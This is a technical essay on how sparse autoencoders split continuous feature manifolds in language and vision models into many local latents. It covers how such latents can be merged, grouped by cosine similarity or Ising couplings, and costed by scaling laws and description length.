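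The narrow wedges and the Fourier modes may describe the same structure. An activation in InceptionV1 is a list of its neurons' values, so the orientation manifold is the path those values follow as a curve rotates. Suppose many neurons have the same response, shifted to evenly spaced orientations. If each responds over half the circle, with the value max(0, cos θ) at an angle θ from its preferred orientation, the first mode carries 84 per cent of the variance that depends on orientation, the second carries 15 per cent and the third none. Narrower responses spread the variance over more modes, as in the measured loop. One can therefore describe the network as containing either a single rippled loop or a ring of narrowly tuned detectors, so a sparse autoencoder that finds local latents has not necessarily split a single feature into pieces.

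### Is the penalty responsible?

Tiling is an artifact of the autoencoder only if the network uses the values between tiles. Bhalla and colleagues offer some evidence that Llama does. When they moved activations in small steps along straight lines between the average activations for neighbouring ranges of a feature, the model's predictions changed smoothly. For example, they tracked the probabilities of words such as "cold", "warm" and "hot" along the temperature manifold.

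Smooth change alone is weak evidence of continuous use, because a network's output always varies continuously with its activations, and blending two separate states can also produce a gradual shift. The temperature result is more persuasive than the weekday one, since real temperatures exist between any two of the averages. For weekdays, the steering experiments by Gupta and colleagues suggest seven separate states. The evidence for continuous use is strongest for the character count, because researchers traced the computation that acts on the curve.

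Even where the network does use a continuum, no study here isolates the effect of the sparsity rule. A dictionary's latents could be local because of an L1 penalty, a tight budget of active latents, the shape of the encoder's receptive fields or the ripples in the manifold. Comparing a flat dictionary with a group dictionary changes several of these at once. A cleaner experiment would hold the network, layer, encoder and number of latents fixed, vary the strength of the penalty or the budget, and count the latents used for each manifold. If the penalty causes tiling, strengthening it should produce narrower receptive fields and more latents per manifold. Bhalla and colleagues already have much of what this experiment needs, including JumpReLU autoencoders at three sparsity levels for each of two dictionary sizes, but their main curve averages over all the architectures they kept.

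## Can merging the latents afterwards restore the subspace?

An analyst can group an autoencoder's local latents after training and treat the group as one multidimensional feature, whatever made the latents local. If the latents tile a circle, merging them recovers the whole plane of the circle but may not recover where each activation lies on it. Merging works only if the analyst can find the right latents among tens of thousands.

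### What a merged group provides

An analyst can read a merged group in three ways. The first is to project the original activation onto the span of the group's decoder directions, which is the subspace of all their weighted sums. The projection keeps only the part of the activation that lies in the span. This method uses the autoencoder only to locate the subspace and ignores the latents' values.

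The analyst can instead run the autoencoder with every latent outside the group set to zero. For a group G, this gives the reconstruction

x̂_G = Σ zᵢ(x)Dᵢ, summed over the latents in G

Or the analyst can use the values zᵢ(x) themselves as coordinates and leave out the decoder directions.

Bhalla and colleagues compared all three on the weekdays and colours in Llama 3.1 8B, with only three latents per feature. They plotted the main directions of variation in each version beside those of the full activations. The projection reproduced the continuous shape most closely.

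Their prompts favoured the projection because little varied in them apart from the feature of interest. In ordinary text, other features also contribute to the projection. Suppose 64 other features are active in a 4,096-dimensional activation, each as long as the circle's radius and pointing in a random direction. Together they typically shift the projected point by an eighth of the radius along each axis of the plane, which changes the angle by about 7 degrees. Related features probably overlap with the plane more than random ones do, and would change the angle more. The reconstruction avoids this interference if the encoder assigns the other features to latents outside the group.

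### Eight tiles on a circle

Eight latents whose decoder directions are 45 degrees apart on the unit circle span the whole plane, so the projection returns every point exactly. The other two readings depend on the code.

With one active latent per point, the latent's value is cos ψ for a point at an angle ψ from the nearest direction. Points 10 degrees to the left and 10 degrees to the right of a tile's centre both give 0.985. The code therefore records which tile a point is in and how far it is from the tile's centre, but not on which side. The reconstruction turns the circle into eight short radial segments, each running from 0.92 to 1 unit from the circle's centre.

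The values alone contain even less information, because the order of the tiles can't be recovered without the decoder directions. Two points in different tiles have lists of values between 1.31 and 1.41 units apart, whether the tiles are neighbours or on opposite sides of the circle.

With two active latents and exact codes, no information is lost. The active latents identify the arc, and the ratio of their values gives the position within it. Neighbouring arcs share a latent, so the values also determine the order of the tiles.

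For a point at an angle ψ from one direction and 45° − ψ from the next, a simple one-pass encoder whose weights point along the decoder directions produces values proportional to cos ψ and cos(45° − ψ). With these values, the decoder puts the point in the wrong place. As the activation moves sideways from the midline between the two directions, the reconstruction moves only about 17 per cent as far. The ratio of the values still determines the angle, so an analyst could recover the position by fitting a new decoder to the group.

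| Code | Projection | Reconstruction | Values alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| One active latent | exact | eight radial segments | tile and size of offset |
| Two active latents, exact codes | exact | exact | exact position |
| Two active latents, one-pass encoder | exact | squeezed towards the midlines | exact position |

### Other ways to lose or add information

An L1 penalty shrinks the latents' values but barely distorts the circle. With λ = 0.1 and the loss that Dalili and Mahdavi use, the best codes for the eight tiles place every reconstructed point between 0.89 and 0.90 units from the centre.

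The penalty also keeps a second latent inactive unless firing would reduce the error by more than it adds to the penalty. Within 2.4 degrees of each decoder direction, only one latent fires, so points equally far to the left and right again can't be told apart. These zones cover about a tenth of the circle. They might explain the slight kinks that Gurnee and colleagues saw near the decoder directions when they rebuilt the character-count curve from ten latents.

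A group that omits some tiles leaves gaps in the reconstruction. If an analyst finds only three of the eight tiles and one latent is active per point, the reconstruction covers 135 degrees of the circle and puts every other point at the centre. Those three tiles still span the whole plane, which may be why the projection did best in the comparison by Bhalla and colleagues, who used three latents for seven weekdays.

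A latent that responds to two features causes the opposite error. Suppose one of the eight tiles points halfway between the circle's plane and the direction of an unrelated feature. The group's span then has three dimensions instead of two, so the projection lets in part of the unrelated feature. The reconstruction contains false points whenever the unrelated feature activates that latent. Bhalla and colleagues name this mixed selectivity as the main reason merging is unreliable.

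Groups can also be too large. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives extreme examples from nine language models, where it measured clusters of latents whose decoder directions span 114 to 935 dimensions. In GPT-2, the cluster spans 455 of the activation's 768 dimensions, so projecting onto that span removes less than half of the space.

The span of the latents' decoder directions can include many dimensions that hardly appear in what the latents jointly reconstruct. The paper adds up the squared lengths of the latents' separate contributions and divides the sum by the squared length of their combined contribution. This ratio is 1.93 in Gemma 2 9B and 456.6 in Qwen 2.5 7B, whereas random sets of latents have ratios just below 1. The contributions in Qwen therefore cancel almost completely.

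These spans also change between training runs. Clusters from different runs of the Pythia 6.9B autoencoder have an average overlap of 0.27, where 1 means identical subspaces and random subspaces of the same size would score 0.03. The overlap is above chance, but merging a cluster would not recover a fixed subspace of the model. The paper is about massive activations, which are a few extraordinarily large values in a network, so the spans of ordinary features may well be more stable.

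### Finding the group by decoder direction

Engels and colleagues were the first to show that merging latents can recover circles from language models. They compare the decoder directions of every pair of latents by cosine similarity and group latents linked by high similarity. They then reconstruct activations from one group at a time, ignoring any activation on which no latent in the group fires, and plot the main directions of variation in the reconstructions.

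They first tried this with a 64-latent autoencoder on synthetic data from two circles in perpendicular planes of a ten-dimensional space. The method separated the latents into the right two groups and recovered both circles almost exactly. This was an easy case, since each data point lay on only one circle and the researchers told the algorithm to look for two groups.

For GPT-2, they divided about 25,000 latents into 1,000 groups and inspected roughly half of them. They found circles for the days of the week, the months of the year and the years of the twentieth century. For Mistral 7B, whose autoencoder has 65,536 latents, they linked each latent to its two nearest neighbours and removed links with a cosine below 0.5. This produced about 2,700 groups, and they inspected around 2,000. Days and months again formed circles, but no other group was clearly irreducible and interesting.

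They also developed automatic scores for irreducibility. Among GPT-2's 1,000 groups, the three circles ranked 9th, 15th and 28th, so the scores can shorten the search, but an analyst would still have to look through other groups to find the circles.

The circles occupied only part of the space spanned by each merged group. They usually appeared in the second and third principal components, while the first tracked intensity, so the points formed something closer to a cone. Merging recovered a space that contained the circle's plane, but the researchers still had to choose the plane within it.

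An intervention on Mistral is the best evidence that Engels and colleagues chose well. They projected the original layer-8 activations onto the weekday plane from the merged group, fitted a circle there using the known days, and moved the activation to another day's position. They scored the result by how much the model preferred the old answer to the new one, so a more negative score means a more effective intervention. The merged plane scored −2.01, compared with −2.58 for a plane fitted directly to labelled activations. At layer 6, the same merged plane scored −2.32 and the same fitted plane scored 0.03. For weekdays, merging found a plane that the model uses, and it carried over to a nearby layer better than the fitted plane did.

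Recovering a circle does not show that the model uses the points between the days. Gupta and colleagues took 49,678 short excerpts of web text that each ended in a weekday and found that the activations formed seven clusters with little between them. Prompts that expressed doubt between two days mostly moved the activation along the line from the centre to one of the days, rather than onto the arc between them. Engels and colleagues found "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday in Mistral, and "winter" between December and January, but these are separate words with their own positions, so they don't show that the circle is continuous.

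### Why tiles of one circle can point in opposite directions

The method of Engels and colleagues relies on tiling, because neighbouring latents in a tiling have high cosine similarity. If the autoencoder had learned perpendicular half-axes instead, their cosines would be 0 or −1 and the method would not group them. With the threshold of 0.5 used for Mistral, an evenly tiled circle needs at least six latents for neighbours to stay linked.

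The eight tiles have these similarities:

| Angle between two tiles | Cosine similarity | Fire together, with exact two-latent codes |
|---|---|---|
| 45° | 0.71 | on half of each tile's points |
| 90° | 0 | never |
| 135° | −0.71 | never |
| 180° | −1 | never |

The average cosine over all pairs is −0.14, lower than the average of about zero for unrelated latents in a high-dimensional space. Grouping latents by average similarity would therefore fail, but following links from neighbour to neighbour succeeds because the chain goes around the whole circle.

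Co-firing is the obvious alternative to cosine similarity. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026), a study of how latents in different layers are related, points out that cosine similarity does not test whether latents are active on the same tokens. The paper also notes that the main advantage of cosine similarity is that it can be computed from the decoder weights without running the model.

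Bhalla and colleagues tested five similarity measures on latents already known to belong to three features in Llama 3.1 8B (colours, days and temperature). They took the top three latents for each feature and calculated the similarity of every pair. A good measure should give high similarity within a feature and low similarity between features.

| Measure | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
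| Decoder cosine | directions of the two latents | failed |
| Pearson correlation | sizes of the two latents' values | failed |
| Pointwise mutual information | joint firing relative to chance | not among the clearest |
| Conditional co-activation | how often one latent fires when the other does | clear groups |
| Ising coupling | direct dependence, given all other latents | clear groups |

They conclude that whether latents belong to the same manifold depends on which ones fire together, not on their directions. The evidence is thin. The nine latents form 36 pairs, only nine of which contain latents from the same feature, and the researchers judged the measures by whether blocks were visible in a plot.

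The choice of latents may also have put cosine similarity at a disadvantage. If Bhalla and colleagues chose these nine latents with their restricted R² procedure, which favours orthogonal directions, we would expect low cosines within a feature. Including only three tiles of a circle also leaves out the intermediate tiles that would have linked them.

The result also conflicts with the experience of Engels and colleagues. In a discussion of Mendel's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* (2024), one of them recalled that cosine similarity worked in practice. They also tried Jaccard similarity, which measures how often two latents fire together relative to how often either fires, but found no interesting clusters.

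Bhalla and colleagues had an easier task than Engels and colleagues. They only had to separate nine relevant latents into three groups, whereas Engels and colleagues were searching a whole dictionary, in which many latents fire together for reasons unrelated to a shared manifold. Co-firing can be useful in a wider search too. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom grouped latents by co-occurrence in GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B and found clusters that they could study individually.

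Direction and co-firing sometimes agree. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that, in large enough groups, latents that fire together also tend to lie near each other, far more than they would in a random arrangement. For example, latents for mathematics and code form a "lobe". But a lobe contains many features, so being in the same lobe is only weak evidence that two latents belong to the same circle.

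*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) argues for measuring redundancy by decoder cosine rather than by similarity between encoder weights. This is compatible with decoder cosine failing to group the latents that tile a manifold, because redundant latents should point the same way, but two latents that tile one circle may point in opposite directions.

Decoder directions can also reveal a group without high pairwise cosines. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses k-subspace clustering, which groups directions that lie close to the same low-dimensional subspace. All eight tiles lie in one plane, which would be very unlikely for eight unrelated directions in 4,096 dimensions, so this method could group even opposite tiles. It would not help with a minimal basis, because any two directions lie in a common plane, so it needs surplus latents, as does the method of Engels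 and colleagues.

### How the Ising model finds groups

Bhalla and colleagues built their search on the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. Each atom in such a magnet points up or down and influences the others. Here each latent takes the place of an atom, with sᵢ = +1 if latent i is active and sᵢ = −1 if it is not. The sizes of the values play no part. The model assigns each pattern of active and inactive latents the probability

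p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

where the first sum runs over all pairs. The number hᵢ accounts for how often latent i fires overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ is positive if latents i and j tend to be in the same state and negative if they tend to be in opposite states, once the states of all the other latents are known.

This last condition distinguishes couplings from correlations. Suppose two latents often fire together only because a third latent, for a topic such as weather, makes both more likely. The two are correlated, but their coupling is zero because neither helps to predict the other once the third latent's state is known.

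Fitting the model exactly would require a sum over every possible pattern, and even 100 latents have about 10³⁰ patterns. Bhalla and colleagues therefore use an approximation called pseudo-likelihood, which predicts each latent's state from the states of all the others. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026), which applies the same model to attention heads, writes this as a logistic regression for each unit:

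log[P(sᵢ = +1)/P(sᵢ = −1)] = 2hᵢ + 2Σ Jᵢⱼsⱼ

Both probabilities are conditional on the other units. Bhalla and colleagues also require Jᵢⱼ to equal Jⱼᵢ and choose the strength of a penalty that removes weak couplings. An autoencoder with 32,768 latents has about 537 million possible couplings, which is why Goodfire mentions the extra computing needed to regroup latents.

According to Bhalla and colleagues, the signs of the couplings show how the autoencoder represents a manifold. If a few latents span the manifold, they fire together and their couplings are mostly positive. If the autoencoder shatters it, the latents exclude one another and their couplings are negative. Dilution gives a mixture of signs, because latents that cover the same region fire together while those for distant regions do not.

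The signs of the couplings are less clear-cut when latents cannot be negative. Four half-axes span a circle, but the two halves of each axis never fire together. Four of the six pairs therefore have positive couplings and two have negative couplings, so the group looks mixed even though it is a basis. Distinguishing spanning from dilution then requires the number of latents, which Bhalla and colleagues include in their definitions.

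Bhalla and colleagues next divide the latents into communities using the Louvain method, which looks for sets of latents whose couplings to each other are much stronger than their overall coupling strengths would predict. They ignore the signs of the couplings, since mutual exclusion can be as good evidence of a shared manifold as co-firing.

### When couplings are hard to detect

The fact that two latents never fire together is informative only if they would sometimes do so by chance. In the synthetic benchmark, each manifold is present in one sample out of 12. If eight latents shatter it, each fires on about one sample in 96. Two independent latents firing at that rate would fire together about 109 times in a million samples, so if they never do, that is strong evidence that they exclude each other.

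Features in a language model may be much rarer. If a feature appears in one activation out of 1,000 and is split evenly among eight latents, each latent fires once in 8,000 activations. Two unrelated latents this rare would fire together by chance only once in 64 million activations, so the tiles of a rare feature look much like unrelated latents unless the sample is very large. The study of attention heads avoids rare firing by counting a head as active whenever its signal is above its own median, which makes every head active half the time, whereas autoencoder latents are sparse by design.

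Overlapping tiles are easier to detect. With exact two-latent codes, the tiles at 0 and 90 degrees never fire together, but whenever the tile at 45 degrees fires, exactly one of them fires too, each on half of the points. If the feature is rare, a plain correlation between those two outer tiles would be close to zero, but the Ising model can still use this pattern because it conditions on the other latents' states.

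### The spectral-gap check

Community detection always returns some groups, including ones with no low-dimensional structure. Bhalla and colleagues therefore run principal component analysis on the codes in each group and look for a spectral gap, a sharp drop in variance after the first few components. A group passes this check if its codes vary mainly along two or three directions.

If the codes are the lists of latent values, this check is a poor test for narrow tiles. With one active latent per point, the eight tiles' values vary almost equally in seven directions. With exact two-latent codes, the first two components explain 43 per cent of the variance, the next two 31 per cent and the two after that 19 per cent. The variance does not drop sharply after the second component, even though the activations form a perfect flat circle.

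The check works better for broad latents. If each latent is active over half the circle, the first two components account for about 84 per cent of the variance. Running the analysis on the group's reconstructions would avoid the problem, because they always lie in the span of the decoder directions, which is two-dimensional here.

### What the search recovered

On the synthetic benchmark, Bhalla and colleagues recovered all eight types of manifold by decoding through the groups their search found, even when no small set of latents spanned each manifold. But the groups were clean only with about 8 to 16 active latents, and fragmented when more were active. Merging therefore worked best near the range where it was least necessary. Dilution, which they report in real autoencoders, was among the hard cases.

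They then applied the method to a BatchTopK autoencoder for Llama 3.1 8B with 32,768 latents and an average of 64 active. It found separate communities for temperature, colours and political bias, three of the nine manifolds they already knew about. It also found a manifold they had not looked for, which represents uncertainty in scientific writing, such as the degree of measurement error. This is useful because nobody supplied labels for it, but they did not check whether the model uses this manifold, as they had done for temperature.

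Finding three known manifolds shows that the search can work on a real network, but it doesn't give a success rate, and a recovered shape does not prove that the group is complete. Bhalla and colleagues call the method "a workaround, not a solution", because mixed latents obscure the firing patterns and the tiling limits how good the groups can be. Goodfire doubts that processing latents after training is the most efficient approach, and is developing architectures that learn manifolds directly.

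### Grouping the components of ICA

Analysts also merge components after ICA, but that task is more constrained. On an isolated circle, ICA returns exactly two components, which span the plane whatever their angle. The two components are uncorrelated, but their squares add up to a constant and so have a correlation of −1, which gives the analyst a clear reason to merge them.

The three readings of a merged group also agree in ICA. Its components are linear functions of the data, and there are as many of them as dimensions, so a group's values determine its reconstruction and vice versa. Neither can lose which side of a tile a point is on or leave part of the circle uncovered. If the components are grouped correctly, their contributions add up to the circle exactly.

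ICA's drawback is that it has no room for superposition. With 4,096 components, it can represent at most 2,048 separate circles, which would leave no components for other features. A sparse autoencoder can represent more features, but its latents no longer form a single set of coordinates for the whole space. The analyst has to determine both how many latents belong to each feature and which ones.

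## How many extra latents does tiling use, and what do they cost?

Latents that an autoencoder uses for extra tiles can't represent other features, and merging the tiles can't recover the features left out. The number left out depends on how common the features are and how quickly extra tiles stop being useful.

### Dividing latents among features

Michaud and colleagues model this division with mathematics that Brill (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, developed for a different problem, how a neural network divides its capacity among clusters of data. They assume that each latent serves only one feature and that the feature subspaces are perpendicular. The average loss is then a sum over features:

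average loss = Σ pᵢ L(nᵢ), with Σ nᵢ = N

Here pᵢ is the frequency of the i-th most common feature, nᵢ is the number of latents it receives, and N is the total number of latents. Frequencies and losses both follow power laws:

pᵢ ∝ i^−(1+α) and L(n) ∝ n^−β

A large α means a few features are far more common than the rest. A large β means a feature's loss falls quickly as it receives more latents.

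One more latent on feature i lowers the average loss by about βpᵢnᵢ^−(1+β). At the best division this gain is the same for every feature, since otherwise moving a latent from one feature to another would lower the loss. Therefore

nᵢ ∝ pᵢ^(1/(1+β)) ∝ i^−γ, where γ = (1+α)/(1+β)

Let F be the number of features that receive at least one latent. The rarest of them has about one, so nᵢ ≈ (F/i)^γ, and adding these up gives

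N ≈ F^γ · (1 + 2^−γ + 3^−γ + … + F^−γ)

If β is greater than α, then γ is less than 1 and the sum in brackets keeps growing with F. This gives F ≈ (1−γ)N, so the number of features found is proportional to the number of latents. With α = 0.5 and β = 2, for example, the autoencoder finds one feature for every two latents.

If β is less than α, the sum approaches a constant, and

F ∝ N^((1+β)/(1+α))

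The exponent is now below 1, so the number of latents per feature rises without limit as the autoencoder grows. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the exponent is 1.05/1.5 = 0.7, so an autoencoder with 100 times as many latents finds only 25 times as many features. In a simulation of this regime by Michaud and colleagues, 100 million latents found about 3 million features.

Extra tiles help least in the bad regime, but the regime is bad because their usefulness declines so slowly. By the formula for the gain, a feature's tenth latent is worth about a thousandth as much as its first if β = 2, but about an eleventh as much if β = 0.05. In the second case, a common feature can absorb latents almost indefinitely, because each is worth only slightly less than the one before.

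With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, about 34 per cent of the latents in a large dictionary go to the most common feature, and about 71 per cent go to the ten most common. In a dictionary of 100 million latents, one feature would have about 34 million tiles. Michaud and colleagues measured loss curves only up to 10,000 latents, so this example extrapolates the power law far beyond their data.

The power law also gives no sensible loss for a feature with no latents, so suppose that a feature's first latent removes half of its loss. At β = 0.05, the second latent removes only 3.4 per cent of what remains, so a feature should get a second latent only if it is at least 29 times as common as the rarest feature that gets one. Tiling therefore starts later than the simple formula implies, but the exponent in a large dictionary is the same.

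### How large β is

The value β = 0.05 comes from hollow spheres of dimension 6 to 8, the worst case in the toy experiments. On thick shells, the loss levelled off early and β was effectively unlimited, so such a feature uses about two latents per dimension no matter how large the dictionary gets.

Even for hollow spheres, an exponent of 0.05 probably overstates the danger. The loss includes the L1 penalty, so with λ = 0.1 it can't fall below 0.0975 on a sphere of radius 1, even with infinitely many latents. This floor makes the loss curve look flatter, but the best division of latents depends only on the part of the loss that extra latents can remove. With the best possible codes, that part is proportional to the squared spacing between directions. On a sphere in d dimensions, it shrinks as n^(−2/(d−1)), where n is the number of latents. The exponent is 2 for a circle, 0.4 in six dimensions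 and 0.29 in eight, though trained encoders may not achieve these rates.

| α | β | Features found grow as | Increase with 100 times the latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | N^0.70 | 25 times |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | N^0.86 | 52 times |
| 0.5 | 2 | N | 100 times |
| 0.34 | 0.05 | N^0.78 | 37 times |
| 0.07 | 0.05 | N^0.98 | 92 times |

By this calculation, a circle is in the good regime unless α exceeds 2. The bad regime is a risk mainly for features with many free parameters and nearly constant intensity. Brill's original model depends on dimension in the same way, since its counterpart of β is a constant divided by the cluster's intrinsic dimension.

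### How large α is

Nobody has a list of a language model's features and their frequencies, so the estimates of α are guesses. Michaud and colleagues derive one from neural scaling laws, which describe how a language model's loss falls as the model gains parameters, but they call this approach highly speculative. If each feature corresponds to something the model learns separately, in order of frequency, the scaling exponent should equal α. Published exponents of 0.07 and 0.34 would then put α between those values.

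Their other guess comes from Gemma Scope. They ranked the latents by firing frequency and measured the slope of log frequency against log rank between ranks 100 and 10,000. The slope was −0.74 for an autoencoder with about 16,000 latents and −0.57 for one with about 32,000. From this they suggest that α would be about 0.5 to 0.7 if each latent were one feature.

That doesn't follow from the paper's definition of α, in which feature frequencies fall as i^−(1+α). Slopes of −0.57 and −0.74 therefore give α values of −0.43 and −0.26. A negative α is possible with a finite number of features, and it puts the autoencoder in the good regime for any positive β. With these values of α, the model would predict only 2.2 to 3.4 latents per feature even at β = 0.05.

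But as Michaud and colleagues point out, latents may not correspond to features. Tiling itself would also change the slope. If a feature has nᵢ tiles that fire one at a time, each tile has frequency pᵢ/nᵢ, which is proportional to nᵢ^β when latents are divided among features in the best way. With β = 0.05, the tiles of a feature with 5,000 tiles fire only about 1.5 times as often as those of a feature with two. So if the autoencoder with 16,000 latents were deep in the bad regime with α = 0.5, its 10,000 most frequent latents should all fire at similar rates. The measured slope instead implies a 30-fold drop in frequency between ranks 100 and 10,000.

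This is evidence against that combination of exponents. It is weaker evidence against tiling in general, because a manifold whose points are unevenly distributed could have tiles with very different frequencies. Features may also differ in β, so a single very common feature whose loss falls slowly could take thousands of latents even if every other feature needed only one.

Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real autoencoders are in the bad regime. Loss curves from real networks can't easily settle the question, because they combine all the features in a layer. *The Geometric Wall* reports that reconstruction error varies sharply between layers and attributes this to the curvature and intrinsic dimension of the activations. That would be consistent with manifolds playing a role, but a higher error doesn't show which features the latents were used for.

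### Many latents without a manifold

An autoencoder can also use many latents for a property that isn't continuous. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences that name two people and then describe one giving something to the other. One property the model tracks is which name came first. This property has only two values, but autoencoders trained on this task divided it among ten or more latents. Each latent fired on a small set of examples that had no clear meaning and overlapped little with the other latents' sets.

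The latents resembled each other across random seeds and across training sets more than chance would predict, so overfitting to a particular training run doesn't fully explain the split. Makelov and colleagues then reproduced the effect in a toy model. Each data point was the sum of random noise and either +μ or −μ, where μ was a fixed vector of length 2 in 100 dimensions and the noise had variance 1 in every dimension. The intended dictionary has two latents, one along μ and one along −μ. In the range where an autoencoder with only two latents had reliably learned this dictionary, the two latents separated the +μ points from the −μ points fairly well.

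The researchers compared the best version of this dictionary with 1,000 latents whose directions were drawn at random from the same distribution as the data. They tuned only the overall scale of the encoder weights. The random latents had a lower total loss at every penalty strength tested, up to the point where the two intended latents almost stopped firing. Too little data can't explain this result, because the researchers fixed the random latents in advance and estimated their loss on the whole distribution. The autoencoders they trained on this data also used many latents.

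The reason is probably the noise. A typical noise vector has length 10, five times the length of μ, and two latents along one line can't reconstruct the noise in the other 99 dimensions. Even random directions can capture a little of this noise, so the extra latents reduce the loss without describing a third group or a curve between the two groups.

A large number of latents for one concept therefore does not prove that the network represents it as a manifold. The decoder directions are a better test, because the tiles of a circle all lie in one plane, while the random latents in this toy model are nearly perpendicular to one another and span all 100 dimensions.

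### The data needed to see every tile

Each tile has to fire in training before the autoencoder can learn where it belongs. Dalili and Mahdavi put a lower limit on the number of samples this takes when one of N tiles is active at a time. For every tile to receive at least one sample with probability 1 − δ, the number of samples n must satisfy

n ≥ (N − 1) · ln(N(1 − δ)/δ)

This is the coupon collector's problem, in which someone buys random cards until the set is complete and waits longest for the last few. With δ = 0.05, 24 tiles need at least 141 samples, while 10,000 tiles need about 121,500. Only tokens where the feature appears count as samples, so if it appears in one token out of 1,000, 10,000 tiles need about 120 million tokens. This requires only one sample per tile, which is very little to learn from.

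They contrast this with estimating the feature subspace as a whole. Their Theorem 4 guarantees an error of at most ε from

n ≥ 128d² · ln(2D/δ) · (t/ε)²

samples, where d is the dimension of the feature subspace, D that of the activation, and t the feature's distance from the origin. This grows only as the square of d, while the number of tiles needed can grow exponentially with d.

Theorem 4 gives a sufficient number of samples, and it is extremely loose, so comparing the two formulas may overstate the advantage of tiles for small d. By these formulas, a circle in a 4,096-dimensional activation needs about 615,000 samples for an error of a tenth of its radius, compared with 141 to see 24 tiles. But the theorem assumes no noise, and without noise any two points of the circle that aren't opposite each other determine its plane exactly. With noise, the true requirement lies somewhere between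 two and 615,000 samples.

Collecting activations takes a lot of compute because every sample requires running the language model. Dalili and Mahdavi found that producing activations from Mistral 7B took about 25 times as long as training on them. For a circle with a few dozen tiles, the extra data is negligible compared with a training set of several hundred million tokens. It becomes a serious burden for rare features and for features with thousands of tiles.

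### Steering and explaining one tile at a time

Researchers often test a latent by steering, which means adding its decoder direction to the activation and observing the change in the model's output. If the manifold is a circle, steering moves the activation in a straight line off the circle. Suppose an activation is at 0 degrees on a unit circle and an analyst adds the direction of the tile at 90 degrees. Adding one unit moves the activation to (1, 1), at 45 degrees and 1.41 units from the centre. Reaching 80 degrees takes 5.7 units and puts the activation 5.8 units from the centre, and no amount reaches 90. A network that has only processed activations near the circle may behave strangely at such distances, so a failed or odd result is weak evidence about what the latent represents.

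Removing the old tile at the same time solves the problem if the analyst knows which tile to remove. When several overlapping tiles are active, all of them have to change. Makelov and colleagues found a similar difficulty when editing the names and name order in their task. With a dictionary built from labelled examples, they could edit a property by exchanging one vector for another. Autoencoders trained on the task's own sentences needed more changes and worked less well, and those trained on general web text often needed 32 or more changes. These properties are discrete, so the result shows that splitting a property across latents makes it harder to edit, but it does not test movement along a manifold.

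Tiling also makes explanations more complicated, because each latent covers only part of the manifold. Goodfire compares the latents to the blind men who each touch one part of an elephant. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra work of explaining the pieces a complexity tax. A geometric description of the whole manifold avoids that work, but *The future of interpretability is geometric* notes that this is possible only where someone has found a way to parameterise the manifold. Where no one has, analysts will need other ways to simplify their explanations.

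### When extra latents are worth having

Sparsity doesn't limit splitting, because a larger dictionary can usually reconstruct activations equally well with fewer active latents. In *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) propose using description length instead. They measure the length of the message needed to send each activation to someone who already has the decoder, which must specify the active latents and their values. By this measure, the best dictionary among those that reconstruct equally well is the one with the shortest average message.

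With K active latents out of N, and B bits for each value, the message needs at most about

K · (B + log₂N) bits

A larger dictionary can reduce K, but each active latent then takes more bits to identify. For a GPT-2 autoencoder with 25,000 latents, 65 of them active, and 7-bit values, the formula gives 1,405 bits per token. Sending all 768 entries of the activation takes 5,376 bits. A dictionary at the other extreme has one latent for every possible text of 128 tokens. Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits for this case, but they multiply the two terms in the brackets instead of adding them. The sum is about 2,006 bits, which is still more than the autoencoder needs. The comparison also favours the autoencoder because the autoencoder loses some information and the other two methods do not.

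A more exact version uses how often each latent fires. If a latent is active with probability q, stating whether it is active takes on average

H(q) = −q log₂q − (1−q) log₂(1−q) bits

Applied to a circle that appears in one token out of 1,000, with 7 bits per value, this gives the following costs per appearance:

| Dictionary | Active at once | Bits per appearance |
|---|---|---|
| 24 tiles | 1 | 23 |
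| 4 half-axes | 2 | 39 |
| 24 tiles | 2 | 44 |
| 24 tiles | 6 | 122 |

Tiles that fire one at a time have the shortest description, provided that an error of 0.6 per cent is acceptable. Doubling their number adds only one bit, which is wasted unless the smaller error is useful. Once two tiles fire together, the description is longer than with the four half-axes, and with six active tiles it is three times as long. By this standard, dilution is much worse than shattering. An L1 autoencoder that adds ever finer pairs of tiles also lengthens the description, even though its loss keeps falling.

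Ayonrinde and colleagues illustrate the same trade-off with two yes-or-no features, A and B. An autoencoder can have one latent for each feature, or three latents for "A only", "B only" and "both". The three-latent version always has fewer active latents on average. Suppose A and B are each present 10 per cent of the time. If they are independent, the three latents take slightly more bits than the two, 0.95 against 0.94. If they occur together 5 per cent of the time, the three latents take only 0.86 bits. Splitting is then worthwhile because "both" is a common event.

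They also applied the criterion to MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, using autoencoders with the same reconstruction error. Autoencoders with very few active latents learned nearly whole digits, and those with many learned small fragments. The shortest description fell between these extremes, with latents for pen strokes that several digits share. Here the criterion selected parts that a person would recognise, but MNIST is much simpler than a language model.

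### Local latents can be easy to label

Description length measures bits, but an analyst also has to label the latents. A label for one tile can be simpler than a label for a whole manifold. "Extreme heat", for instance, is easier to check against examples than "position along a curve of temperatures". Someone who only wants to detect extreme heat may need just the latent for that tile.

Dalili and Mahdavi's tests on GPT-2 give some support for this. A language model described each latent or group of latents from texts that activated it, then used the description to predict which new texts would activate it. The predictions were right for 86 to 88 per cent of texts for single latents, depending on the type of autoencoder, and 83 per cent for groups of six. Dalili and Mahdavi suggest that combining several related values in one group makes its activity harder to describe briefly.

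The easier labels came with less information about position. In another test, a classifier tried to identify which member of a family, such as which weekday, a text mentioned. It was 86 per cent accurate using the values of one group of six latents, but at most 69 per cent accurate using up to six separate latents. This comparison may be somewhat unfair to tiles, because the researchers chose latents by how well they detected the whole family, so they would have passed over a latent that detected only Tuesday.

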